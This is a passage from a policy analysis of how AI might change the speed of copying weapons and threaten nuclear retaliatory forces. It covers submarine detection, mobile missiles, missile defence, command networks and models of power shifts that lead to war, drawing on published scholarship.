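Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the best weapons have become so complex that latecomers no longer gain an advantage by copying what works and skipping the inventor's mistakes. Political scientists long assumed that latecomers have this advantage, and the paper argues that they did have it with battleships. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Tiny errors matter too, since three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make an entire stealth aircraft visible to radar.

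Stolen plans are of little use to a country without the right laboratories, machine tools and workers. John Walker's spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to copy them. The Soviet Union later bought better machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, which broke Western export controls by selling them.

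Plans also leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and can't fully write down. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Even the inventor can lose this knowledge. When the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it could no longer make a material codenamed Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

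Gilli and Gilli's main test compares Germany's copy of HMS Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China had many more advantages than Germany. Its hackers accessed about 50 terabytes of data on Pentagon servers, including fighter designs, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia. Yet its J-20 took about 20 years to enter service, as long as the F-22, and was still inferior. It flew with underpowered engines, although China had spent some $22 billion on engine development in five years. The J-20's estimated price of $100 million to $120 million was only 16 to 30 per cent below the F-22's.

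### The case that copying is getting easier

China has made progress since 2019. EurAsian Times' *China's J-20 "Fat-Neck" Closes Gap with F-35* reports that an improved J-20 has flown with the powerful engine that China had struggled to develop. According to 19FortyFive, American engines are still more reliable in sustained use, but the lead is shrinking. An analyst at the Lowy Institute who has followed China's armed forces for most of his career says outsiders generally underestimate how fast those forces modernise. He points to photographs from late December 2024 that show two new Chinese fighters of the generation after the F-22. If China is now designing such aircraft at about the same time as the United States, its slow start with the J-20 is a poor guide to how far it will lag in the next generation.

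MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capabilities to its strategy of absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that advanced technology is hard to copy. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States should not expect the kind of long lead in drones and AI that it kept in stealth and precision-guided weapons, because cheap drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and armed groups.

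Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different weapons. A quadcopter is easier to copy than a jet engine because anyone can buy the parts. People who fear a decisive advantage worry most about weapons such as software that finds submarines in existing sensor data. These weapons are closer to the quadcopter in how easily they can be copied, provided the copier has similar sensors.

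A rival may not need to copy a weapon if it can counter it. Gilli and Gilli acknowledge that a countermeasure can cancel an invention's advantage, but they ask whether China can become as powerful as the United States, which requires fighters of its own. Deterrence requires less. If the United States developed a way to find Chinese submarines, China could protect its deterrent by making the submarines quieter or relying more on mobile missiles, without learning to find American submarines.

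### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a weapon depends on what a state needs to adopt it. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the two main requirements are money and organisational change. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, so a state that can pay for them can usually use them. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require major reorganisation, and most countries have preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

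Horowitz (2018) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the inventor of a technology can lose its lead by organising badly to use it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, realised that the carrier's aircraft could attack on their own. A weapons laboratory could make the same mistake if it used AI to write reports while a rival rebuilt its whole design process around AI.

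Horowitz also expects technologies with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military ones. AI models have many commercial uses, but much of what a weapons laboratory adds to them, such as secret test data, has none. The ability to design a warhead with AI may therefore spread more slowly than the models themselves.

### What Soviet spies passed on

The best-documented case of stolen weapons knowledge is the Soviet atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway describes how it began in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). In July 1941, British scientists concluded in the secret MAUD report that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. By October a Soviet agent had passed the report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the spies' information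 was too good to be true.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year later. He recognised it as the work of very good physicists and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. He could judge this because the Soviet Union had strong physicists of its own. Two of them had already calculated in an unpublished 1941 paper that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of material.

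The most valuable secrets came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who joined Los Alamos in 1944. He explained implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze nuclear material until it detonates. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he also provided a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions. The laboratory's history paper, *Oscar Seborer*, reports that Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also spied at Los Alamos. Seborer was an engineer there whose spying remained hidden for 70 years. He passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). With several sources, the Soviet Union could check one spy's information against another's.

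After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash atomic bomb programme. According to the New York Review of Books, Kurchatov's strategy was to follow the American route, pursuing both plutonium and uranium bombs.

### How much time the spies saved

Holloway thinks the stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years, but that it could have built the bomb without them. In *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that the atomic spies together saved them about two years. These are all informed guesses, since nobody can know how long the Soviet project would have taken without the stolen secrets.

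The first Soviet nuclear test came 49 months after the first American one. If the spies saved one to two years, it would otherwise have taken 61 to 73 months, so espionage let the Soviet Union catch up 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. That gain is substantial, but smaller than one might expect given that the spies supplied a sketch of the finished bomb.

The main reason is that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, which espionage could not supply. In August 1945, it did not know where it would get enough. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov reportedly said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951, more than 600,000 people worked on the project. About half were mining or looking for uranium and another third were in construction, which left only about 100,000 in the laboratories and the plants that produced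 nuclear materials.

### How AI could help a copier

AI could remove some of the obstacles that Gilli and Gilli describe, such as the volume of stolen data. If 1 per cent of the 50 terabytes was plain text, at about two kilobytes a page, that would be 250 million pages. A thousand analysts, each reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year, would need about two years to read it. AI agents could sort the data much faster, translate it, and match a drawing in one folder to a test report in another.

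AI could also speed up reverse engineering, which is working out how to make something by studying the finished product. Software is well suited to this because an AI agent can run its copy beside the original, compare the results and try again immediately. The models that broke into the Zero Energy network needed similar skills to work out how an unfamiliar system behaved. Someone who steals a rival's code also has to adapt it, much as the AI agents behind September's factoring records adapted existing software.

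Gilli and Gilli observe that the complexity of fighter jets has moved from hardware to software, which in 2019 made them harder to copy. If AI is better at software than at metalwork, this shift may now make them easier to copy. Gilli and Gilli's view that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition was reasonable in 2019, but it looks doubtful now that AI has discovered a new attack on lattice cryptography.

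Anyone copying a weapon could use AI to make up for some of the experts they lack. In 1950, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make an atomic bomb. A model trained on the open literature on explosives and metals can suggest why a part failed or what an unfamiliar component is for, although it may be wrong about details that were never published.

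Laboratories that adopt AI may also make their know-how easier to steal. An engineer who rejects a design on instinct leaves no record, but an AI agent can leave a record of every design it tried and its stated reasons for rejecting most of them. A spy who stole the independent logs that URSA's developers recommend would get much of the reasoning that blueprints leave out.

A rival could also steal the AI model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, a fiftieth of the data the Chinese hackers reached. As Horowitz notes, running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it. One theft could therefore give a rival the tool its competitor uses to develop every weapon, though the stolen copy would soon be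 out of date if the rival could not improve it.

Many states would not need to steal a model, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A weapons laboratory can then run one on its own secret network without the developer knowing.

Stolen material may also be false. AI makes it easy to fill a server with convincing but flawed designs, and a copier who knows this has to check everything. Beria wrongly suspected that the intelligence his spies gathered on the American atomic bomb was disinformation, but a spy chief today might have better reason to suspect the same of stolen designs.

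### What a copier still has to make

An imitator with perfect files and an excellent AI model would still have to manufacture the weapon. AI can suggest how to make a turbine blade, but the imitator has to find out whether its factory can cast the blade without cracks. Shipbuilding workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their best productivity. AI might shorten their training, but they would still need time to practise.

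Test data can be equally hard to replace. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions and China 45, so American laboratories have far more results to check simulations against. Stolen data would help China only if its engineers also knew how the Americans took the measurements and which ones they distrusted.

The inventor faces most of these physical obstacles too. What matters for the lead is which of the two loses more time to them.

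### Measuring a lead in generations

In a simple model, the leader fields a new generation of weapon every *I* years and its rival needs *L* years to copy each one. The lead, measured in generations, is *L*/*I*. If *L* is six and *I* is ten, the lead is 0.6. If AI makes invention *i* times faster and copying *c* times faster, the lead is multiplied by *i*/*c*.

| Invention | Copying | Interval (years) | Lag (years) | Lead (generations) |
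|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 5 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 times faster | 5 times faster | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 times faster | 5 times faster | 5 | 1.2 | 0.24 |

If the leader is 0.6 generations ahead, the rival matches each generation before the next one arrives. At 1.5 generations, the rival never catches up and spends half its time one generation behind and half two behind.

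If invention and copying both become five times faster, the lead stays at 0.6 generations but shrinks from 6 years to 1.2. This is partly reassuring because the leader has less time to exploit each advantage. But the rival is still behind 60 per cent of the time, and over 20 years it would face ten short periods of weakness instead of two long ones, so the danger of more frequent surprises remains.

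The atomic bomb gives a rough idea of a realistic starting point. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb 7.3 years after its first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 4.1 years after the United States did, so the American lead was about 0.56 generations. Without Soviet spies, the lead would have been 0.7 to 0.8 generations.

AI will probably not speed up invention and copying equally, because they may involve different amounts of physical work. Suppose AI makes all digital work ten times faster and physical work no faster, and that half the ten-year interval is digital. The interval shrinks to 5.5 years. If half of the copier's six-year lag is also digital, the lag shrinks to 3.3 years and the lead stays at 0.6 of the interval. If only a fifth of the lag is digital, because the copier spends most of its time learning to manufacture, the lead grows to about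 0.9. If four-fifths is digital, because the copier mostly has to sort files and rewrite software, the lead falls to 0.3. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore suggests that AI will lengthen leads in jet engines, while leads in software may shrink.

In the model, the rival copies every generation in turn. A rival that skipped a generation or invented something of its own could catch up sooner.

### Data that would show which is happening

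The most direct evidence would be the dates on which the leader and its rival first tested each kind of weapon. Analysts could calculate how long the rival took to match each weapon and how long the leader took to develop the next one, then compare weapons developed before AI with those developed with it. If both times fell by the same proportion, AI would be helping copiers as much as inventors. But new generations of major weapons are rare, so a clear answer could take decades. Smaller items such as drone software and jammers change much more often and would give earlier results.

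Researchers could also run an experiment like the trial with instrument brackets. Some teams would design a bracket from a requirement, and others would reproduce a finished one from an incomplete set of drawings. Half the teams in each group would use AI. If AI cut the copying teams' time by half but the design teams' time by only a fifth, that would suggest leads in simple parts will shrink. Intelligence agencies could secretly repeat the experiment with captured equipment.

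AI models are the best current example of fast copying. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent on performance in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

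These figures are compatible, because a small gap in scores can mean a long lag. If the best models gain only 4 per cent on a test over nine months because they are already close to full marks, a 3 per cent gap equals almost seven months of progress.

Being nine months behind is also less of a handicap for a weapons laboratory than it sounds. A Chinese model nine months behind today's best is much newer than o3, the model installed at Los Alamos in 2025. A Chinese laboratory that adopts new models quickly could have better tools than an American one that waits for security approval. The Carnegie Endowment found in August 2026 that barriers will slow the US military's adoption of AI, especially in physical autonomous systems.

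### Chip controls as a way to keep the lead

The United States has tried to slow China's AI development since 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and a laboratory needs more to run many AI agents at once. Horowitz expected high computing costs to slow the spread of AI and increase the inventor's advantage.

The controls appear to have had some effect. Ahmed lists them among the pressures on Chinese AI companies, along with a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In the model above, if both sides would otherwise become five times faster but the controls limited the copier to four times, the American lead would be 0.75 generations instead of 0.6.

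Being behind in AI matters more as weapons development gets faster. Nine months is a minor delay for a state that needs six years to copy a weapon, but it is more than half of a 1.2-year lag.

However, controls also encourage Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence says American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese ones take a leaner approach and may give up some performance. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so slowing one or two would not hold back the country.

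The controls are also poorly suited to constraining weapons laboratories. A laboratory needs only a small share of a country's chips, and the government can give it priority, so a shortage would hurt ordinary companies long before it stopped warhead simulations. Some AI-assisted design, such as URSA's work on fusion capsules, also needs only modest computing power. The controls do more to limit projects that depend on huge numbers of agents, such as the mass search for breakthroughs that Generous and colleagues imagine.

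American policy has also changed direction. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect. The rule would have limited chip exports to most of the world. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the department argued that it would have stifled American innovation. Selling chips widely helps fund the next generation of American technology, but it also makes it easier for other states to catch up.

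## Whether faster design could defeat a nuclear retaliatory force

Even a lead of several years in weapons gives a state no decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival that can still retaliate. As Lieber and Press have argued, more accurate weapons and better sensors are making retaliatory forces harder to protect. *The Standstill Conundrum* warns that sensors and data analysis may leave states unable to guarantee a nuclear response.

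Lieber and Press described a trend that predates today's AI models. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI-assisted weapons development could complete it.

### Why the attack must be nearly perfect

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one weapon survives, and the chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

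In practice, the attacker's failures would probably be correlated. If the attacker uses the same algorithm to find every launcher, one good decoy design could fool it everywhere. The table compares three attacks that each leave one surviving launcher on average.

| Cause of failure | Chance that no weapon survives | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bad luck with each weapon | 37% | Usually one or two survive |
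| A 10% chance that the enemy has a good decoy | 81% | About nine survive if it does |
| A 1% chance that the whole method fails | 99% | All 100 survive |

(In the middle row, the attacker destroys 99.9 per cent of the weapons if there is no such decoy and 90.9 per cent if there is.)

For a given average success rate, correlation between the outcomes of individual attacks makes complete success more likely, but makes failure much worse. The attacker therefore also has to judge whether its method has a hidden flaw, which it can't learn by counting successes against its own test targets. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a US Air Force target-recognition program that did well until testers changed the sensor's angle and the number of missiles in view. The program was then right about 25 per cent of the time but reported an accuracy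 of 90 per cent.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect an attack has to be. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. US policy, they said, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. At the other extreme, NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

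These views fit different situations. A government that believes nuclear war is about to start anyway might settle for losing two cities instead of 20. But one deciding in peacetime whether to disarm a rival would be risking those two cities for dominance, so it would want to be almost certain of success.

### A forecast of cheap disarming weapons

According to Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an attacker would have to keep the rival from launching its missiles on warning of an attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken the taboo, because they could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

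Pimpale argues that high costs have protected deterrence more than physical limits have. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, while a rival without the same AI would still pay the old price. The country leading in AI could then afford several huge projects at once.

The evidence for a tenfold fall in costs comes partly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on production and launch. If AI made everything except production and launch free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. For a tenfold fall, production and launch would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper, but Pimpale's forecast assumes no progress in robotics.

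Pimpale replies that the parts are also expensive because of the intellectual work behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But Pimpale attributes this to low production volumes, which spread the cost of design and testing over few units. A constellation of 100,000 satellites would spread it over many more, even without AI. Fetter and Sankaran report that an Iridium communication satellite cost about $50 million to build in the late 1990s and that a Starlink satellite costs about $250,000. So the cost of space hardware could plausibly fall dramatically, but the country with the best AI might not be the only one to benefit.

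Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state could achieve a breakout two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. It assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, that either the United States or China pulls well ahead, and that the leading country's defence industry has adopted AI wherever it can. The most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison. Pimpale calls the analysis qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret.

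Two to five years would be very fast for one major weapon, let alone several, given that US programmes take over 12 years on average. It may also be longer than the lead in AI lasts. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months. If that lead held, China would reach the AI level that started the American project well before the project was finished. The forecast therefore depends on the gap growing. Pimpale thinks it could, because AI helps to improve AI and governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories.

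### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear retaliatory force to defeat. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia, according to Fetter and Sankaran.

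A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a quantum magnetometer might detect the disturbance from five kilometres away instead of a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even with this range, scanning the whole patrol area once a day would take 10,000 drones in constant flight or 100,000 underwater ones. Watching all of it continuously would take millions of floating sensors.

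Pimpale relies on satellites to find submarines. They would use radar to spot the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers to look for the submarine itself down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Radar can detect the surface waves from a shallow, fast submarine, but missile submarines can avoid this by going deeper and slowing down. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres would produce no detectable waves.

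The most recent sceptical study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), finds that only one of the much-discussed technologies would improve submarine detection, namely AI that processes the sound picked up by listening devices. Sanchez expects "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" gains and thinks a real threat to submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez argues that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible.

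AI can make better use of faint signals, but it still has to distinguish them from noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that searching a large area involves thousands or millions of such decisions an hour. A system that makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000 raises ten false alarms an hour. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more submarines. A submarine's owner can also make the search harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater.

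Russian and Chinese submarines are easier targets than American ones. They have to pass close to US allies to reach the open ocean, so both countries keep them in "bastions", waters near home that aircraft, mines and attack submarines can defend. American attack submarines are the main threat to them there, and the US Navy had only 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

Only a few missile submarines may be at sea in peacetime, which helps an attacker. But if four are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of tracking and sinking each one, it still has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

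The case is therefore strongest for American submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think these submarines vulnerable. Stefanick is confident about American, Chinese and Russian submarines for the next 20 years, partly because the three countries should improve their undersea sensors at about the same pace. A large lead in weapons design by one country would break that assumption. Defenders would still have an advantage, since sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home than in a distant ocean.

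### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which crews can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Satellite photographs are not enough to track them because cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

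Radar works at night and through cloud, but good coverage is expensive. The Congressional Budget Office studied a military radar constellation in 2007, when an extra satellite cost about $1 billion. Covering an area 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 of them. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, but they survey about a hundredth as much ground, so matching one large satellite would still cost $500 million to $1 billion. A tenfold fall in costs would bring a system of that size within reach of several governments.

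The attacker would then have to pick out the launchers from other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that an algorithm which mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Reducing this to one false target per launcher would require an error rate of one in a million. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary lorry. No camera, however sharp, could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

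MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that studies that find mobile missiles vulnerable assume their owners operate them badly, and finds that simple changes in how crews move and hide are enough to protect them today. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's doctoral thesis, similarly concludes that missile owners can defeat radar satellites with cheap measures, some of them already available.

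But none of this helps a launcher parked in its garrison. A surprise attack could destroy it without any tracking, so its owner has to send some launchers out before a crisis begins. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival who sees launchers preparing to leave might be tempted to strike before they do.

### Missile defence

An attacker with a good missile defence would not have to destroy every weapon before launch. Suppose each of the 100 weapons in the earlier example is a missile with one warhead, and the attacker fires four interceptors at each missile that is launched. Pimpale puts the success rate of current American interceptors at 55 per cent. If the interceptors fail independently, all four miss about 4 per cent of the time, and the chance that no missile gets through rises from 37 to 96 per cent. This is why Pimpale says missile defence makes the scheme viable.

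The United States has 44 of these interceptors, enough to engage 11 missiles if it fires four at each. They could not stop an attack from a single surviving submarine with 200 warheads. Warheads can also travel with decoys that look the same to radar, and adding decoys is often much cheaper than adding interceptors.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the cost advantage that missiles have over interceptors. In the article's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side building missiles wins any spending contest. The defence would win if an interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall in cost. The forecast tenfold fall would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile, and the defence would still lose if it needed four interceptors for each missile, even before counting decoys.

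The longer study suggests that a superpower could afford around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. SpaceX plans to launch 400 Starlink satellites at a time. If the interceptors were as compact, putting them up would take 250 launches, and other countries would see every one. A rival could respond with more missiles and decoys, or with weapons that avoid the defence, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

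### Command and warning systems

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American system for warning leaders and transmitting their orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Retaliation might follow even if no order got through. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

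Cyberattack is the threat that AI could increase soonest. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces relied on, but the Ukrainians could still defend themselves. Fetter and Sankaran infer that sophisticated attacks of this kind may work only once, when nobody expects them.

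The sceptical case predates the break-in by OpenAI's models to the Zero Energy network, so its argument about hacking is now the most dated part. But breaking into a test network is much easier than disabling several separate systems at a chosen minute, when some of them have no digital parts. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker can't rehearse on the real network without appearing to start a war, and that rehearsing on a copy is limited by what the attacker knows about the original.

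A short delay in responding is most dangerous for missiles in silos, because everyone knows where the silos are. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might have destroyed all 1,398 Soviet silos. Countries with silos therefore plan to launch before the incoming warheads land. Pimpale calculates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and give the order. If that is right, an attacker might not need a cyberattack to destroy the missiles before they leave their silos, though it would still have to deal with the defender's submarines.

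New technology also helps the defender. A few large satellites now carry most warnings and orders, but a constellation of 30,000 small ones would keep about two dozen in view of any point on Earth, and the owner could quickly replace any that were lost. Fetter and Sankaran think such constellations would generally strengthen deterrence.

### Does the faster designer win every round?

Defenders have a countermeasure for each of these threats. Pimpale accepts this but expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the defender's task is easier. A state can put netting over a road or drive its launchers faster without advanced AI, while the attacker has to solve one of the hardest sensing problems.

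In a simple model, the attacker needs *a* months to defeat each counter-measure, and the defender then needs *d* months to field another. The force is therefore exposed for *d*/(*a* + *d*) of the time. If *a* is 24 and *d* is 6, it is exposed 20 per cent of the time. If AI cuts *a* to 6, the figure rises to 50 per cent, though each new counter-measure still ends the exposure until the attacker defeats it.

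A disarming attack also requires every part of the force to be exposed at once. If submarines, mobile missiles and silos were each exposed half the time, independently of one another, all three would be exposed together only an eighth of the time. But one advance in AI could expose all three at once, and the attacker might then have an opportunity to strike half the time.

The attacker also has to know when that chance has come. Rivals don't usually show all their decoys and jammers in peacetime, so an attacker could design a new algorithm every week without finding out whether it works. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile defences failed at first because of debris from Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight. Engineers made 11 changes to the software before the system worked against those missiles. They could do so because Iraq kept firing, whereas an attacker who launches a disarming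 nuclear strike gets only one attempt.

Pimpale's claim is most plausible for software that reinterprets data the attacker already collects because, as Winter-Levy notes, the rival might not notice such an advance. For now, the evidence favours the sceptics on submarines and missile defence. It supports them less strongly on mobile missiles in garrison, and it is weakest on command networks, where neither side can publish what it knows.

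### How fear can destabilise a safe force

A government can act as if it were vulnerable even when it is not. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that Chinese experts worry about AI weakening nuclear deterrence. Pimpale expects governments with such fears to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching on warning, even before the attacker completes its huge projects.

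Suppose a state's retaliatory force is completely safe, but its leaders don't believe it and adopt a policy of launching on warning. The policy would add a risk of accidental nuclear war without protecting the force from any actual threat. If the chance that a false alarm starts a nuclear war is 0.5 per cent each year, the chance over 20 years is almost 10 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, but false alarms have happened several times.

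Other precautions carry similar risks. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. A government that lets junior officers launch, in case an enemy cuts off its orders, makes an unauthorised launch more likely. A government that discovers a foreign spy program in its command network may think an enemy is preparing to attack, even if the program was only collecting information.

The fear of being disarmed would be worst during a conventional war. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines in the South China Sea might also come across missile submarines, and Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear force. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) predicts that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars will be much harder than most analysts believe.

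Some responses to the same fear are much safer. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman cites, argued that instability caused by AI is "not completely unsolvable" and gave the example of strengthening missile silos to survive a first strike. Stronger silos and better-hidden launchers let leaders wait until they are sure an attack is real. Leaders who do not trust those protections may consider attacking first.

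## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's development

A government that expects a rival's new weapon to leave it much weaker can bargain and adapt, or it can attack while its chances are still good. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

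### When a declining state prefers war

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid power shift can cause war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Better intelligence would therefore not prevent such a war.

In a simple version of the argument, two states divide something worth 1 each year, and whoever wins a war gets all of it from then on. The declining state would win with probability *p* if it fought now and *q* if it fought next year or later. It values next year at a fraction *d* of this year, and war costs it *c* a year. Fighting now is therefore worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year the rival needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is worth *d*(*q* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) today.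 The declining state prefers war if

*d*(*p* − *q*) > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*)

Suppose the state's chance of winning is about to fall from 60 to 30 per cent and *d* is 0.9, so the left side is 0.27. The state fights if *c* is 0.2, which makes the right side 0.06, but waits if *c* is 5, which makes it 0.54.

Taken literally, the formula implies that this state fights whenever *c* is below 2.3. That threshold is too high, because once *c* exceeds *q* the formula implies that the rival could take more than everything. If losing everything is the worst that can happen, the state fights only when *c* is below 0.5.

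Nuclear weapons greatly increase *c*. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 a year on the attacker on this scale, even a 1 per cent chance of it adds 1 to *c*, which is enough to prevent war in the example. But *c* is measured relative to the value of what the two sides are fighting over. A government that thought its survival was at stake might value the prize five times as highly, which would reduce a *c* of 1 to 0.2, low enough that it would fight. People who expect nuclear-armed states to attack each other over AI are mostly assuming stakes this high.

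### How speed changes the calculation

Faster development makes war more attractive to a declining state because the state loses the same amount of power in less time. If the fall from 60 to 30 per cent took ten years, the state would lose three percentage points a year. With *c* at 0.2, the left side would be 0.027 and the state would wait, because its rival could compensate it for each small loss. If the same fall took four years or less, the state would fight.

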